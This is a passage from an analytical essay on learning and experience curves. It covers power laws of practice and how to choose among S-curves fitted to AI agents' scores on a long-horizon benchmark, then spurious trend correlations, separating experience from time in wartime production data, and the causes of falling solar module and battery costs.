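*Rule Learning and the Power Law* also supports the point about averaging. It describes giving the same task to a computer chunking model and to 14 people. Individual results were noisy, and the smooth power law appeared only in the average across people.

One reply from defenders of the power law was that people change strategy partway through a task, so a single curve mixes two or more learning processes, and a power law may still hold within each strategy. In *Human learning*, Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu discuss the power law alongside a sum of exponentials with different time scales. Such a sum could arise within one person if some parts of a skill improve in minutes and others over weeks, so an individual's curve might look like a power law without any averaging across people. Rosenbloom's later retrospective,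 *A cognitive odyssey*, still calls the law "a pervasive regularity in human performance", which is hard to dispute as a description of group averages.

The exponential has since needed correcting too. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) object that power laws and exponentials both assume that gains shrink steadily from the first trial, which is sometimes clearly false. Three of the four authors had written the 2000 paper. The team compared the candidate equations with a statistical method that accounts for differences in their flexibility. In a clear majority of the types of experiment they examined, they report support for a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly before the usual pattern sets in.

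Even that may be too smooth for long-term learning. In *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning*, Lu, Marghetis and Yang (2022) describe people who master an adequate strategy, stop improving, get worse while they try a better one, and then surpass their old level. The paper leaves open which equation fits best.

The evidence that individual learning doesn't follow a power law is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. The exponent of a group's practice curve partly reflects how much its members differ, so it can't be read as how fast a person learns. Comparing it with an AI model's exponent would mean comparing a property of a group with a property of a single system.

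### Choosing between S-curves that fit equally well

The same difficulty came up with AI agents that improve while they work on a task. In *EdgeBench* (2026), the Seed team at the Chinese company ByteDance gave five agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. Each agent had 12 hours per attempt and could submit work, get feedback and try again. The researchers tracked the best score so far on each task and averaged it over all tasks. The average followed the S-curve in log time, which they call a log-sigmoid, with an R² of 0.998.

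They also fitted three other S-curves and a straight line in log time. The last column below gives the fraction of the ceiling at which each curve rises fastest in log time.

| Form | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Steepest at |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 0.50 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 0.50 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 0.37 |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 0.63 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 | Constant slope |

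The straight line fits clearly worse, even after allowing for its having one fewer constant. The errors of the four S-curves differ by at most 0.014 of a point. These errors come from fits to the full record, so they don't show which curve forecasts best. The researchers did test forecasting with the log-sigmoid. They fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest to within one point for every agent. This is the right kind of test, but the forecast covered less than one doubling of time, and the agents' scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12.

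Since the fits couldn't settle which curve to use, the researchers chose the log-sigmoid for its mechanism. They picture a task as a network of small achievements, where earlier ones help unlock others. If y is the fraction of the attainable score that an agent has reached, progress in log time is proportional to y(1 − y), because it requires both earlier successes to build on and something left to achieve. The Weibull curve instead suits repeated independent attempts, where a longer run just gives more chances of success.

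To test that alternative, they ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, once continuously and once as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. This is good evidence that the agent builds on its earlier work, and that evidence doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

It doesn't single out the log-sigmoid, however. Suppose the remaining gap on each task shrinks exponentially, at rates that vary between tasks as in the gamma calculation with a = 1. The average gap is then 1/(1 + bt), and the average score is the ceiling multiplied by bt/(1 + bt), which is exactly a log-sigmoid with β = 1. Other mixtures of exponentials give a β below 1, and the scores at two, four and eight hours imply values of roughly 0.4 to 1.1 for the five agents. Independent attempts at tasks of unequal difficulty, or an agent that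 closes a fixed share of each task's remaining gap every hour, could therefore produce much the same average curve as the network of achievements.

The network explanation also holds only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, because an average of widely scattered S-curves generally isn't a log-sigmoid. Individual tasks in *EdgeBench* showed long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some setbacks. The theory allows for jagged single curves, but we can't tell from the smooth average whether the midpoints are close enough together.

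Choosing a curve by its mechanism is reasonable when the fits are tied, as long as the mechanism remains a hypothesis. The researchers call their choice "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion". It would be circular to then cite the log-sigmoid as evidence for the mechanism. This is tempting because benchmark scores also tend to follow a log-sigmoid as developers scale up training, and *EdgeBench* presents the two kinds of learning as having the same mathematical form. But four S-curves fit almost equally well, so the similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

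The researchers propose checking where the curve is steepest, which would distinguish the log-sigmoid from the Gompertz and Weibull curves, but not from the log-probit. Most of their scores come too late for this check. Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so it had already reached half its ceiling by two hours unless that ceiling is above 78. A sharper test would need frequent scores from the first two hours and a value for the ceiling that doesn't come from the curve being tested.

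## Separating the effect of experience from the passage of time

An experience curve can fit its data almost perfectly even if experience has no effect on cost. Cumulative output never falls, and in most industries unit cost falls over time. Any two quantities that each move steadily in one direction will be closely correlated, even if they are unrelated.

### Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain

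The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001). He imagined eight years in which the sea rose in Venice and bread became dearer in Britain, each for its own local reasons:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

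On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between sea level and bread price is 0.99.

Sober's target was a principle of the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, that behind every improbable coincidence there is a common cause. In terms of probabilities, two events A and B are correlated if they occur together more often than chance would bring them together:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

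Under Reichenbach's principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes both more likely and accounts for the whole correlation. Suppose two lamps often go out at the same moment because the power fails. Once we know whether the power has failed, we learn nothing more about one lamp by looking at the other.

In Sober's example, sea level is above its eight-year average in half the years, and so is the price of bread. If the two were independent, they would both be above average in a quarter of the years, but they are both above average in half. Yet nobody would look for a common cause, so Sober concluded that the common cause principle is false.

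In a reassessment also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, San Pedro reviews two replies. The economist Kevin Hoover answered that the figures show only an association within a sample. In his view, a real correlation belongs to the process that generates the figures, and nobody has shown that one process generates both series. The philosopher Daniel Steel thought the correlation was genuine but artificial. If both quantities are higher in the later of two periods, they will be correlated when the periods are pooled, even if they are unrelated within each period. Steel accepted that Sober had found a counterexample, and held that the principle can't be applied to series with a trend.

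San Pedro's own reply divides the years into early and late. Bread prices and sea levels are both always above average in the last four years and never in the first four. Once we know whether a year is early or late, knowing the price of bread doesn't help us predict the sea level. "Being a late year" therefore meets all of Reichenbach's formal conditions for a common cause, although a date can't cause anything. San Pedro takes this as a sign that the correlation comes only from the shared trend. On this view, Reichenbach's principle survives because two rising series are bound to coincide, which leaves no improbable coincidence to explain.

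On all these views, two series rising together is no evidence of a connection between them, so whether Reichenbach's principle survives matters little to a forecaster. San Pedro also cites a mathematical result that, for any finite set of correlations, one can construct events that meet Reichenbach's formal conditions. Meeting those conditions is therefore not enough to show that something is a cause.

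Statisticians had known about the problem for much longer. In 1926 Udny Yule asked why unrelated series sometimes give what he called nonsense correlations. In one of his examples, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate between 1866 and 1911.

In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that the problem doesn't require a steady trend. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. The relationship was statistically significant by the standard test for about three-quarters of the pairs. Economists call this a spurious regression. Granger and Newbold treated a close fit as a warning sign when its errors persisted from one period to the next.

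### How two steady trends make a power law

For experience curves, the problem has an exact form, which the technology researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in the 1970s. Suppose that cumulative output Y grows at a constant rate g, and that cost C falls at a constant rate m for reasons unrelated to output:

Y = Y₀·e^(gt)

C = C₀·e^(−mt)

The first equation gives the time at which output reaches any particular level:

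t = (1/g)·ln(Y/Y₀)

Putting this into the equation for cost removes time altogether:

C = C₀·(Y/Y₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. It follows from the two growth rates alone, whatever makes the cost fall.

For example, suppose output grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to experience. If output has grown at that rate for a long time, cumulative output also grows by 30% a year. The continuous rates are g = ln 1.3 = 0.262 and m = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the exponent is 0.40 and each doubling appears to cut cost by 24%. This is because cumulative output doubles every 2.6 years, and cost falls by 24% in that time regardless. An engineer who plotted cost against cumulative output would find a plausible experience curve, a little steeper than Wright's.

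The apparent effect of experience also depends on how fast output happens to grow. In each row below, cost falls by the same 10% a year:

| Yearly growth of output | Time for output to double | Apparent cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 54% |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 41% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 24% |
| 60% | 1.5 years | 14% |
| 100% | 1 year | 10% |

This is why Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law, which Nagy and colleagues treat as rival hypotheses, are so hard to tell apart. Comparing forecast errors across 51 technologies does little to show which law is right for the same reason.

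The two explanations fit the old data equally well and give different forecasts only when the growth of output changes. Suppose a government doubles the industry's growth from 30% to 60% a year. If experience causes the fall in cost, cost will drop by about 17% a year and after ten years will be 15% of today's level. If cost depends only on time, it will keep falling by 10% a year and will be 35% of today's level after ten years.

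### When lower prices drive production

So far output and cost have followed separate trends. In a real market, customers buy more when the price drops, so falling cost can cause output to rise. Matt Clancy's newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* gives an example of an energy technology whose cost falls by 20% every two years, however much anyone produces. Each price cut doubles demand, which takes cumulative output from 0.4 to 0.8 megawatts and then to 1.6. Cost therefore falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, as Wright's law predicts, but here the lower prices cause the increase in production.

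Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined both directions in one model. He let cost fall partly through experience, with a true exponent b, and partly at a yearly rate h for every other reason, including research, ideas from other industries and economies of scale:

C = C₀·e^(−ht)·Y^(−b)

The bias follows in four steps.

1. Cumulative output grows at rate g, so cost falls at the rate p = h + bg. Nordhaus assumed that prices fall at the same rate.
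2. Demand grows at the rate g = εp + z. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%, and z is the growth in demand that would occur at constant prices, from rising population and income.
3. Each rate depends on the other. Solving the two equations together gives p = (h + bz)/(1 − εb) and g = (εh + z)/(1 − εb).
4. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output on logarithmic axes measures the ratio p/g, which is (h + bz)/(εh + z).

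The measured exponent exceeds the true one by

h·(1 − εb)/(εh + z)

This is zero only if h is zero or εb is exactly 1. It is positive whenever there is other progress and εb is below 1. If the true exponent is 0.25, εb is below 1 for any elasticity below 4.

Nordhaus worked through an example of a typical industry in which the price elasticity of demand is 1, costs fall 1% a year for reasons other than experience, and demand grows 4% a year for reasons other than price. If experience has no effect, the measured learning exponent is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which would appear as a 13% cost reduction per doubling of cumulative output. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4, so a real reduction of 16% would appear to be 24%.

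The formula also explains Clancy's example. Demand there grows only because the price falls, so z is zero and the measured exponent is 1/ε, whatever the true exponent is. The slope of the graph therefore depends only on how buyers respond to price, even though it appears to describe production. If a 20% price cut doubles demand, the elasticity is about 3.1 and the measured exponent is 1/3.1, or 0.32, the same as Wright's.

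In this model, responsive demand alone does not bias the measured exponent, which is correct when h is zero. But the model has no random disturbances. Thompson (2012) simulated a case that includes them in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cost in his simulation depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, and demand responded to price. Experience had no effect on cost, but regressions of cost on experience still showed one. A lucky saving that lasts for several months would contribute to this result, because it brings in extra orders while cost is still below its trend. Thompson accepts that the link between cost and cumulative output is among the best documented in economics, but he objects that there is little direct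 evidence that it reflects learning by organisations.

### What happens when time enters the regression

One remedy is to include both cumulative output and calendar time in the regression and see which one matters. In San Pedro's terms, calendar time stands in for everything else that changed over the years. Nordhaus tried this regression on American data and got poor results.

He began with productivity in the whole non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. When he left time out, the experience exponent was 0.28, which means a plausible 18% cut in costs per doubling of experience. Including time raised the exponent to 2.15, which would mean a 77% cut per doubling. Actual improvement was slow, so something else would have had to push costs up by about 7% a year.

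Nordhaus then estimated exponents for 34 industries, chosen because their output and prices are well measured. Without a time trend in the regression, only 4 of the 34 exponents fell in the range he considered plausible, 0 to 0.5. The median was 1.16 and the highest was 10.1. When he added a time trend, the correlation between the old and new estimates was only 0.009.

These results show how unstable the estimates are. They don't show that experience is useless in a factory, because they cover the whole economy and broad industry groups, whereas Wright studied a single aircraft type. The estimates are unstable because experience, measured as a running total, smooths out the ups and downs of production. Lafond and colleagues give an example from the US Army Air Forces between January 1942 and January 1944, when monthly growth had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points for production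 but only about 0.6 for cumulative production. A quantity that grows this evenly is almost a straight line when plotted against time on a logarithmic scale. A regression that includes both experience and time can therefore attribute more of the effect to one and less to the other with hardly any change in fit. Statisticians call this multicollinearity, and it also affects forecasts of AI, because computing power has grown steadily with time.

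A wrong exponent can distort models that choose between energy technologies, because a high exponent makes each unit produced today appear to lower all later costs. Nordhaus calculated that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, modellers underestimate the full cost of another unit by 39% to 51% if they assume an exponent of 0.2 when costs really fall for other reasons.

### Differences, uneven growth and outside shocks

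Comparing changes instead of levels removes much of the false correlation. In Sober's example, the sea rises by 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1 from year to year, while the price of bread rises by 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 1. The correlation between these changes is 0.47, compared with 0.99 between the levels. It depends entirely on the one year in which the sea rose by 3, and with only seven changes, chance alone would often produce a correlation that large.

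For an experience curve, the same step turns Nordhaus's cost equation into

change in log C = −h − b × (change in log Y)

The constant term is now the time trend, and the slope is the effect of experience. This works only if the growth rate of experience varies. If cumulative output rises by exactly 2% every month, all the points on the graph fall on one vertical line, and we can't estimate a slope from them. Taking differences also doesn't remove reverse causation, because a sudden price cut can still cause a sudden rise in orders.

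More data can help a little. Lafond and colleagues report that weekly data from Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson's study of defects in a car factory gave opposite signs for time and experience, but that this conflict disappeared in the larger set of daily data. The two effects are still hard to separate in a longer record if production grew smoothly throughout, so a forecaster needs data from a period in which production rose, stalled and fell.

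Dealing with reverse causation requires a case in which something other than cost drove production. The ideal would be an experiment in which a government told randomly chosen factories how much to make. Without one, an outside shock can work if it changes what customers order for reasons unrelated to price. The shock has to be large and affect many products, because one factory's history will always contain other changes.

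### American production in the Second World War

The war met these requirements better than almost any other episode in industrial history. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders depended on military needs. In 1940 the official criteria for placing contracts included price, speed and quality. By March 1942 the only criteria were fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board noted in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

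Cost still had some influence. An efficient supplier could hope for more orders, and the government may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Lafond and colleagues argue that these effects were small, because most manufacturers were already working near full capacity and the military needed ships, tanks and bullets as well as planes.

Production also grew unevenly, which made it possible to separate experience from time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously. This decline fits an effect of experience much better than an effect of the current rate of production, but a steady time trend could also have produced it. Experience and time can be separated only by comparing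 many products with different production histories.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data:

- The labour data contain 152 monthly series of hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft at particular factories, 5 cover ships and 23 cover Ford products, mostly vehicles.
- The product data contain 523 military products of all kinds, each with one unit cost from early in the war and one from late in it. The late and early costs come from a once-secret handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
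- The price data contain monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department, from January 1942 to August 1945.

For the product and price data, they also had to estimate how much experience each industry had before the war. They assumed that experience with each aircraft type started at 20% of its wartime total, because American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter of which 680 were made, the assumed starting point was therefore 136 aircraft.

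They then regressed the change in cost on the change in experience, with a constant for the time trend. The trend has to be the same for every product within a data set.

| Data | Experience exponent, time left out | Experience exponent, time included | Cut per doubling, time included | Time trend | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.25 | 0.22 | 14% | 2.2% a month | 33% |
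| Unit costs of products | 0.10 | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% a month | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.19 | 0.11 | 7% | 0.4% a month | 54% |

The last column comes from simple arithmetic. In the labour data, cumulative output grew by about 20% a month on average. Multiplying that by the exponent of 0.22 gives a fall in hours of about 4.4% a month. The time trend adds 2.2%, which is a third of the total fall of 6.6%.

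Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also describes the contributions as being in "roughly similar proportions". The three shares average close to a half, but they range from a third to three-fifths. Adding the monthly rate of production made almost no difference in any of the data sets, so economies of scale don't seem to explain the result.

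### How firm the even split is

Adding time to the regression changed the estimates far less than it changed Nordhaus's. Lafond and colleagues ran separate regressions on the 118 labour series with at least ten observations. With some exceptions, each product's exponent was about the same with and without a time trend. The correlation between experience and time ranged from 59% to 86% in the three data sets, whereas an earlier study of the chemical industry had correlations above 90% among all its explanatory variables.

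The labour data give the strongest evidence that experience matters, but the division between experience and time depends on the method. A regression on levels instead of changes gives an experience exponent of 0.30 and a time trend of only 0.4% a month. By the same calculation as before, time would account for about 6% of the decline instead of 33%. The errors in the levels regression persisted from month to month, which is Granger and Newbold's warning sign and one reason Lafond and colleagues preferred changes. But the regression on changes accounts for only 13% of the variation in monthly changes in hours.

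The results from the price data are much less secure. Lafond and colleagues excluded the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, where prices rose, leaving seven series. When the regression included both experience and time, neither effect was significant at the usual 5% level. When each series could have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margins of error included the original estimate. The same change made no difference to the labour results.

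The split also depends on how much experience is assumed to predate the war. A larger starting total makes wartime growth in experience look smaller, and many of the alternative assumptions increased the share attributed to time. Lafond and colleagues found that this share could exceed about 70% only with implausible starting totals. Assuming that past experience loses value over the months also raised time's share slightly.

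The meaning of the time trend is also unclear. With all the variables included, the trend in the labour data is equivalent to about 29% a year, whereas Nordhaus estimated that productivity in the whole business sector grew by about 1% a year after the war. General technological progress can't plausibly account for a 29% rate, so the trend must include changes particular to wartime factories, such as new machinery. A forecaster therefore shouldn't read "time" as progress that would have happened without the war.

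### Bombers and Liberty ships

Mishina reached a different conclusion in *Learning by New Experiences*, a close study of Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316.

An ordinary experience curve fits these data well, accounting for 92% of the variation. Its exponent is 0.47, which means that hours per aircraft fall 28% with each doubling of cumulative output. But its errors follow a clear pattern, especially in 1944. Output peaked at 362 aircraft in March, then fell as Boeing began converting the factory to build a newer bomber, the B-29. In December the plant delivered 100 aircraft, and each took 21,357 hours, 39% more than in August. Cumulative output was still rising, so under Wright's law the hours should have kept falling.

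Mishina tried measuring experience by the factory's highest monthly output so far. He calls this "learning by stretching", because it grows only when a plant has to do something it has never done before. His regressions also included the current rate of production and capital per worker. Without peak output, cumulative output had an exponent of 0.29. Adding peak output reduced this to 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and peak output itself had an exponent of 0.44. These results suggest that a factory learns almost nothing from building another hundred aircraft at the same pace.

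The evidence for this comes mostly from the last nine months of a 40-month record. Until March 1944, peak output and current output were almost the same series, with a correlation of 0.996, so only the cutback could separate them. Converting to the B-29 caused confusion in the same months, and Mishina concedes that this confusion might have hidden some learning, although he thinks the cutback itself explains the rise in hours.

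Lafond and colleagues answer that Mishina's finding doesn't generalise in their data. For example, labour hours for Ford's armoured car kept falling after production had dropped. But they don't report testing peak output against cumulative output as an explanation. Both rose as production built up, so some of the improvement they attribute to experience could come from the challenge of producing at a new rate. This matters for forecasting because, if Mishina is right, an industry that settles at a constant rate of production will stop improving, while under Wright's law it will keep improving, but ever more slowly.

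American yards built cargo vessels called Liberty ships in large numbers, and the labour needed per ship fell. Besides experience, the main possible cause is capital. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed most of the fall to learning from production. Peter Thompson later collected better records of the yards' equipment, and in 2001 he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated the effect of learning. He attributed the rise in labour productivity mainly to the yards' additional capital.

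That explanation fits the B-17 plant less well. Boeing had 96% of its wartime investment in Plant No. 2 in place by the end of 1942, but the hours per aircraft kept falling until August 1944. Capital may therefore explain little of the later improvement in Seattle, even if it explains much of the improvement in the shipyards. Lafond and colleagues had no comparable capital records for their own products, so they can't tell how much capital contributed to those improvements. They suggest that growing investment in machinery may be one reason labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs in their data.

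### What the war cannot show about the channel

Because outside demand drove production, the wartime study gives good evidence that ordering more of a product tends to lower its cost, but it can't show how. The effect attributed to cumulative output could come from anything that grew along with it, such as workers' practice, better management, new machinery, or research on the product. A shipyard that bought a crane for every twenty ships it built would appear to benefit from experience even if its workers learned nothing.

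The effect of research is particularly hard to account for because Lafond and colleagues could find no monthly figures for research spending by product. This spending grew quickly during the war. If it lowered costs, some of its effect would be attributed to experience and some to time, making both estimates too high. Lafond and colleagues think the error is limited because military research often aimed at better weapons, which can cost more to make.

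Someone who only wants to know whether a large order will make trucks cheaper doesn't need to identify the channel, provided that the new factory resembles the old ones. The average is still a rough guide, because the effect of experience varied widely between products. Many wartime factories also made a fixed design in huge numbers. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 after the first 134 aircraft and built 6,847 more, with changes mainly to the armament. Lafond and colleagues warn that many of today's experience curves cover a succession of designs, so the wartime exponents may not apply to them.

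## What makes production costs and practice times fall

A factory's costs can fall because its engineers find cheaper methods, the factory grows, or its suppliers cut their prices. When the decline ends depends on the cause. Savings from growth stop when factories stop getting bigger, but better methods keep lowering costs until engineers have little left to find. The wartime data showed that larger orders tend to lower costs, but not which of these causes was responsible.

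### Searching for a cheaper method

In the simplest model, a factory tries new methods at random and keeps the cheapest one found so far. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) uses this kind of search to explain why unit costs often fall as a power law of cumulative output.

Suppose the possible methods for a job have costs spread evenly between zero and $100. Let c be a cost as a fraction of $100. The probability that all of n randomly chosen methods cost more than c is (1 − c)^n, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected cost of the cheapest:

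∫ (1 − c)^n dc = 1/(n + 1)

The best method therefore costs $50 on average after one trial, $25 after three, $10 after nine and $1 after 99.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give an intuitive reason for this pattern. A successful trial halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. For example, one trial in ten beats a method that costs $10, but only one in a hundred beats a method that costs $1.

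The exponent depends on how rare the cheap methods are. If the share of methods that cost less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small, the expected best cost eventually falls as n^(−1/γ). An even spread has γ = 1. With γ = 3, only one method in a thousand costs less than $10, and the search goes more slowly:

| Methods tried | Best cost, γ = 1 | Best cost, γ = 3 | Cut from the row above, γ = 3 |
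|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $75 | |
| 2 | $33 | $64 | 14% |
| 4 | $20 | $53 | 17% |
| 8 | $11 | $43 | 19% |

With γ = 3 the cuts approach 21% per doubling, close to Wright's 20%. The cuts are smaller at first, and Muth noted that real costs also tend to fall more slowly early on than the later power law implies. His model also accounts for irregular progress and its eventual end, because the factory searches a fixed set of possibilities.

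Only some distributions of costs produce a power law. If the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve, for example, very cheap methods are so scarce that each doubling of trials eventually brings a smaller percentage cut than the last. If the best possible method costs $20, the curve levels off there. New science can make cheaper methods available after a search has stopped finding them. Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) treats applied research as a search within a distribution, and basic research as a way to shift that distribution or find new ones.

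Cost in the model also depends on the number of trials rather than the number of units produced, so the model leads to Wright's law only if trials grow in proportion to cumulative output. If a laboratory runs the same number of trials every month, cost follows a power law in calendar time. If the total number of trials grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially with time, as in Moore's law.

### How links between components slow the search

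In most products, engineers can't change one part without affecting others. McNerney and colleagues extended the search to a product with many components, each of which affects its own cost and the costs of d − 1 others. Each trial has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it, including itself.
3. Draw new costs for all d at random.
4. Keep the new costs only if their sum is lower than before.

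If each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that d new costs add up to less than 0.1 is 0.1^d/d!. That is 1 in 10 for one component, 1 in 200 for two and 1 in 6,000 for three. The exponent is 1/(γd), so a product with more links improves more slowly. The total number of components doesn't change the exponent, though having more components prolongs the slow start.

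Some components of a real design are harder to improve than others. In the long run, the component that improves most slowly accounts for most of the remaining cost and sets the exponent for the whole product. If only one component is this slow, cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. If several are equally slow, their improvements average out and the curve is smoother. Two products can therefore have the same exponent even though one improves steadily and the other in jumps.

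We can't infer how complex a design is from an exponent of 1/3, because it fits three linked components with γ = 1 as well as one isolated component with γ = 3. McNerney and colleagues concede that γ is hard to measure independently. They also assume that every trial is blind and that the links never change, but a competent engineer learns from past attempts and may redesign a product to remove troublesome links.

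### Savings that look like learning

The search model describes how improvements are found, but not who runs the trials. Workers on the factory floor could run them, or a research laboratory could. Costs can also fall without any search by the producer.

Economies of scale are the cause most easily mistaken for experience. A larger plant spreads the cost of its buildings, equipment and management over more units. In one estimate for solar factories, labour, equipment and other running costs per module fall 17% with each doubling of plant size (an exponent of 0.27). If plant size doubled whenever cumulative output doubled, those costs would follow a 17% experience curve even if nobody had learned anything. The two explanations imply different costs when production shrinks, because a smaller plant loses its economies of scale but its staff may keep what they know.

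Research spending tends to grow with sales, so its effects are also hard to distinguish from those of experience. Progress elsewhere can lower a producer's costs too, either because a supplier improves and input prices fall or because the producer borrows methods developed in another industry.

### Why solar modules became cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) separates these causes for solar modules (panels). Module costs fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The paper uses an engineering equation rather than a regression. The equation adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the plant, then divides the total by the power of the modules that pass inspection.

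To find how much one variable contributed, they multiplied the typical size of each cost it affects by the logarithm of the change it caused, and added the results. The cost of silicon fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt between 1980 and 2001, so its typical size was (10.88 − 0.56)/ln(10.88/0.56), or $3.48. The same calculation gives $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for running the plant, for a total of $12.33. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight converted to electricity, rose from 8% to 13%, which lowered all three costs per watt. Its contribution was $12.33 × ln(13/8), or about $6 of the $25 fall.

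The table gives each variable's share of the decline. A negative share means that the variable raised costs.

| Variable | Change, 1980 to 2001 to 2012 | Share, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8%, 13%, 15.2% | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Cost of other materials | Fell throughout | 22% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon price per kg | $126, $36, $26 | 18% | 3% | Other industries, then scale |
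| Silicon used per area of wafer | Fell by about five-sixths | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Wafer area | 90, 156, 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Plant size per year | 1, 13, 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% | Scale |
| Share of output without faults | 75%, 86%, 95% | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
| Running costs at a fixed plant size | Rose, then fell | −5% | 4% | Unclear |

Adding up the contributions by cause gives the following shares:

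| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Solar modules had followed an experience curve since the 1970s, with costs falling about 20% for each doubling of cumulative production, yet Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 7% of the decline to learning by doing. They define it narrowly, as small improvements from repeating routine production, and count anything that required a laboratory or an experimental production line as research. The line between the two is partly a matter of judgement. If half the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use came from routine production, learning by doing would account for about 20% of the decline, and research would still be the largest cause over the whole period.

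The shares for 1980–2012 mostly describe the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall happened. But a learning curve on logarithmic axes shows percentage cuts, and cost fell by 86% before 2001 and by 74% afterwards. Weighting each period by its fall in log cost raises the share attributed to scale from 22% to about 30%. The main cause also changed while cost kept falling, so a forecaster who had identified the main cause in 1995 would have had the wrong one for 2010.

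Other industries also helped lower solar costs. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mainly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected. Kavlak and colleagues put the share of savings from outside the solar industry at 23% at most. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) later traced individual innovations to their origins. According to pv magazine, it identified 81 since 1970, including some from metallurgy, glass making and oil drilling. The study doesn't divide the savings among them, but it strengthens the case that solar's experience curve partly reflects progress in other industries.

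Even so, the 2018 study estimates that policies to expand the market produced about 60% of the decline in costs, through larger plants, production experience and private research. This assumes that companies accounted for half the effect of research. Which of these lowered costs may not matter to a government that wants cheaper panels, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to apply the curve to a field without factories.

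### Learning by doing in battery factories

The share due to learning by doing looks much larger for electric car batteries. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Drive Down the Cost* that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2% with each doubling of its own cumulative production, after allowing for scale, input prices and progress across the industry. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from Stanford's research centre on China's economy (SCCEI), attributes 42% of the cost decline from 2013 to 2020 to this learning and another 34% to industry-wide technology.

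Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers inferred them from car prices and how buyers responded to them. To deal with reverse causation, they used government subsidies as an outside shock. Some suppliers gained experience faster because their customers' cars qualified for larger subsidies. From 2016 to 2019, China also restricted subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic producers.

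The factories mostly learned how to run a delicate process. Battery production has hundreds of settings to adjust, and tiny impurities can ruin a cell. At Tesla and Panasonic's Nevada factory, 80% to 90% of output was initially scrap, and reducing this to 15% took years. Barwick and colleagues think the learning came mainly from engineers and managers who tuned the process, whereas in aircraft and shipbuilding, workers became quicker at repeated tasks.

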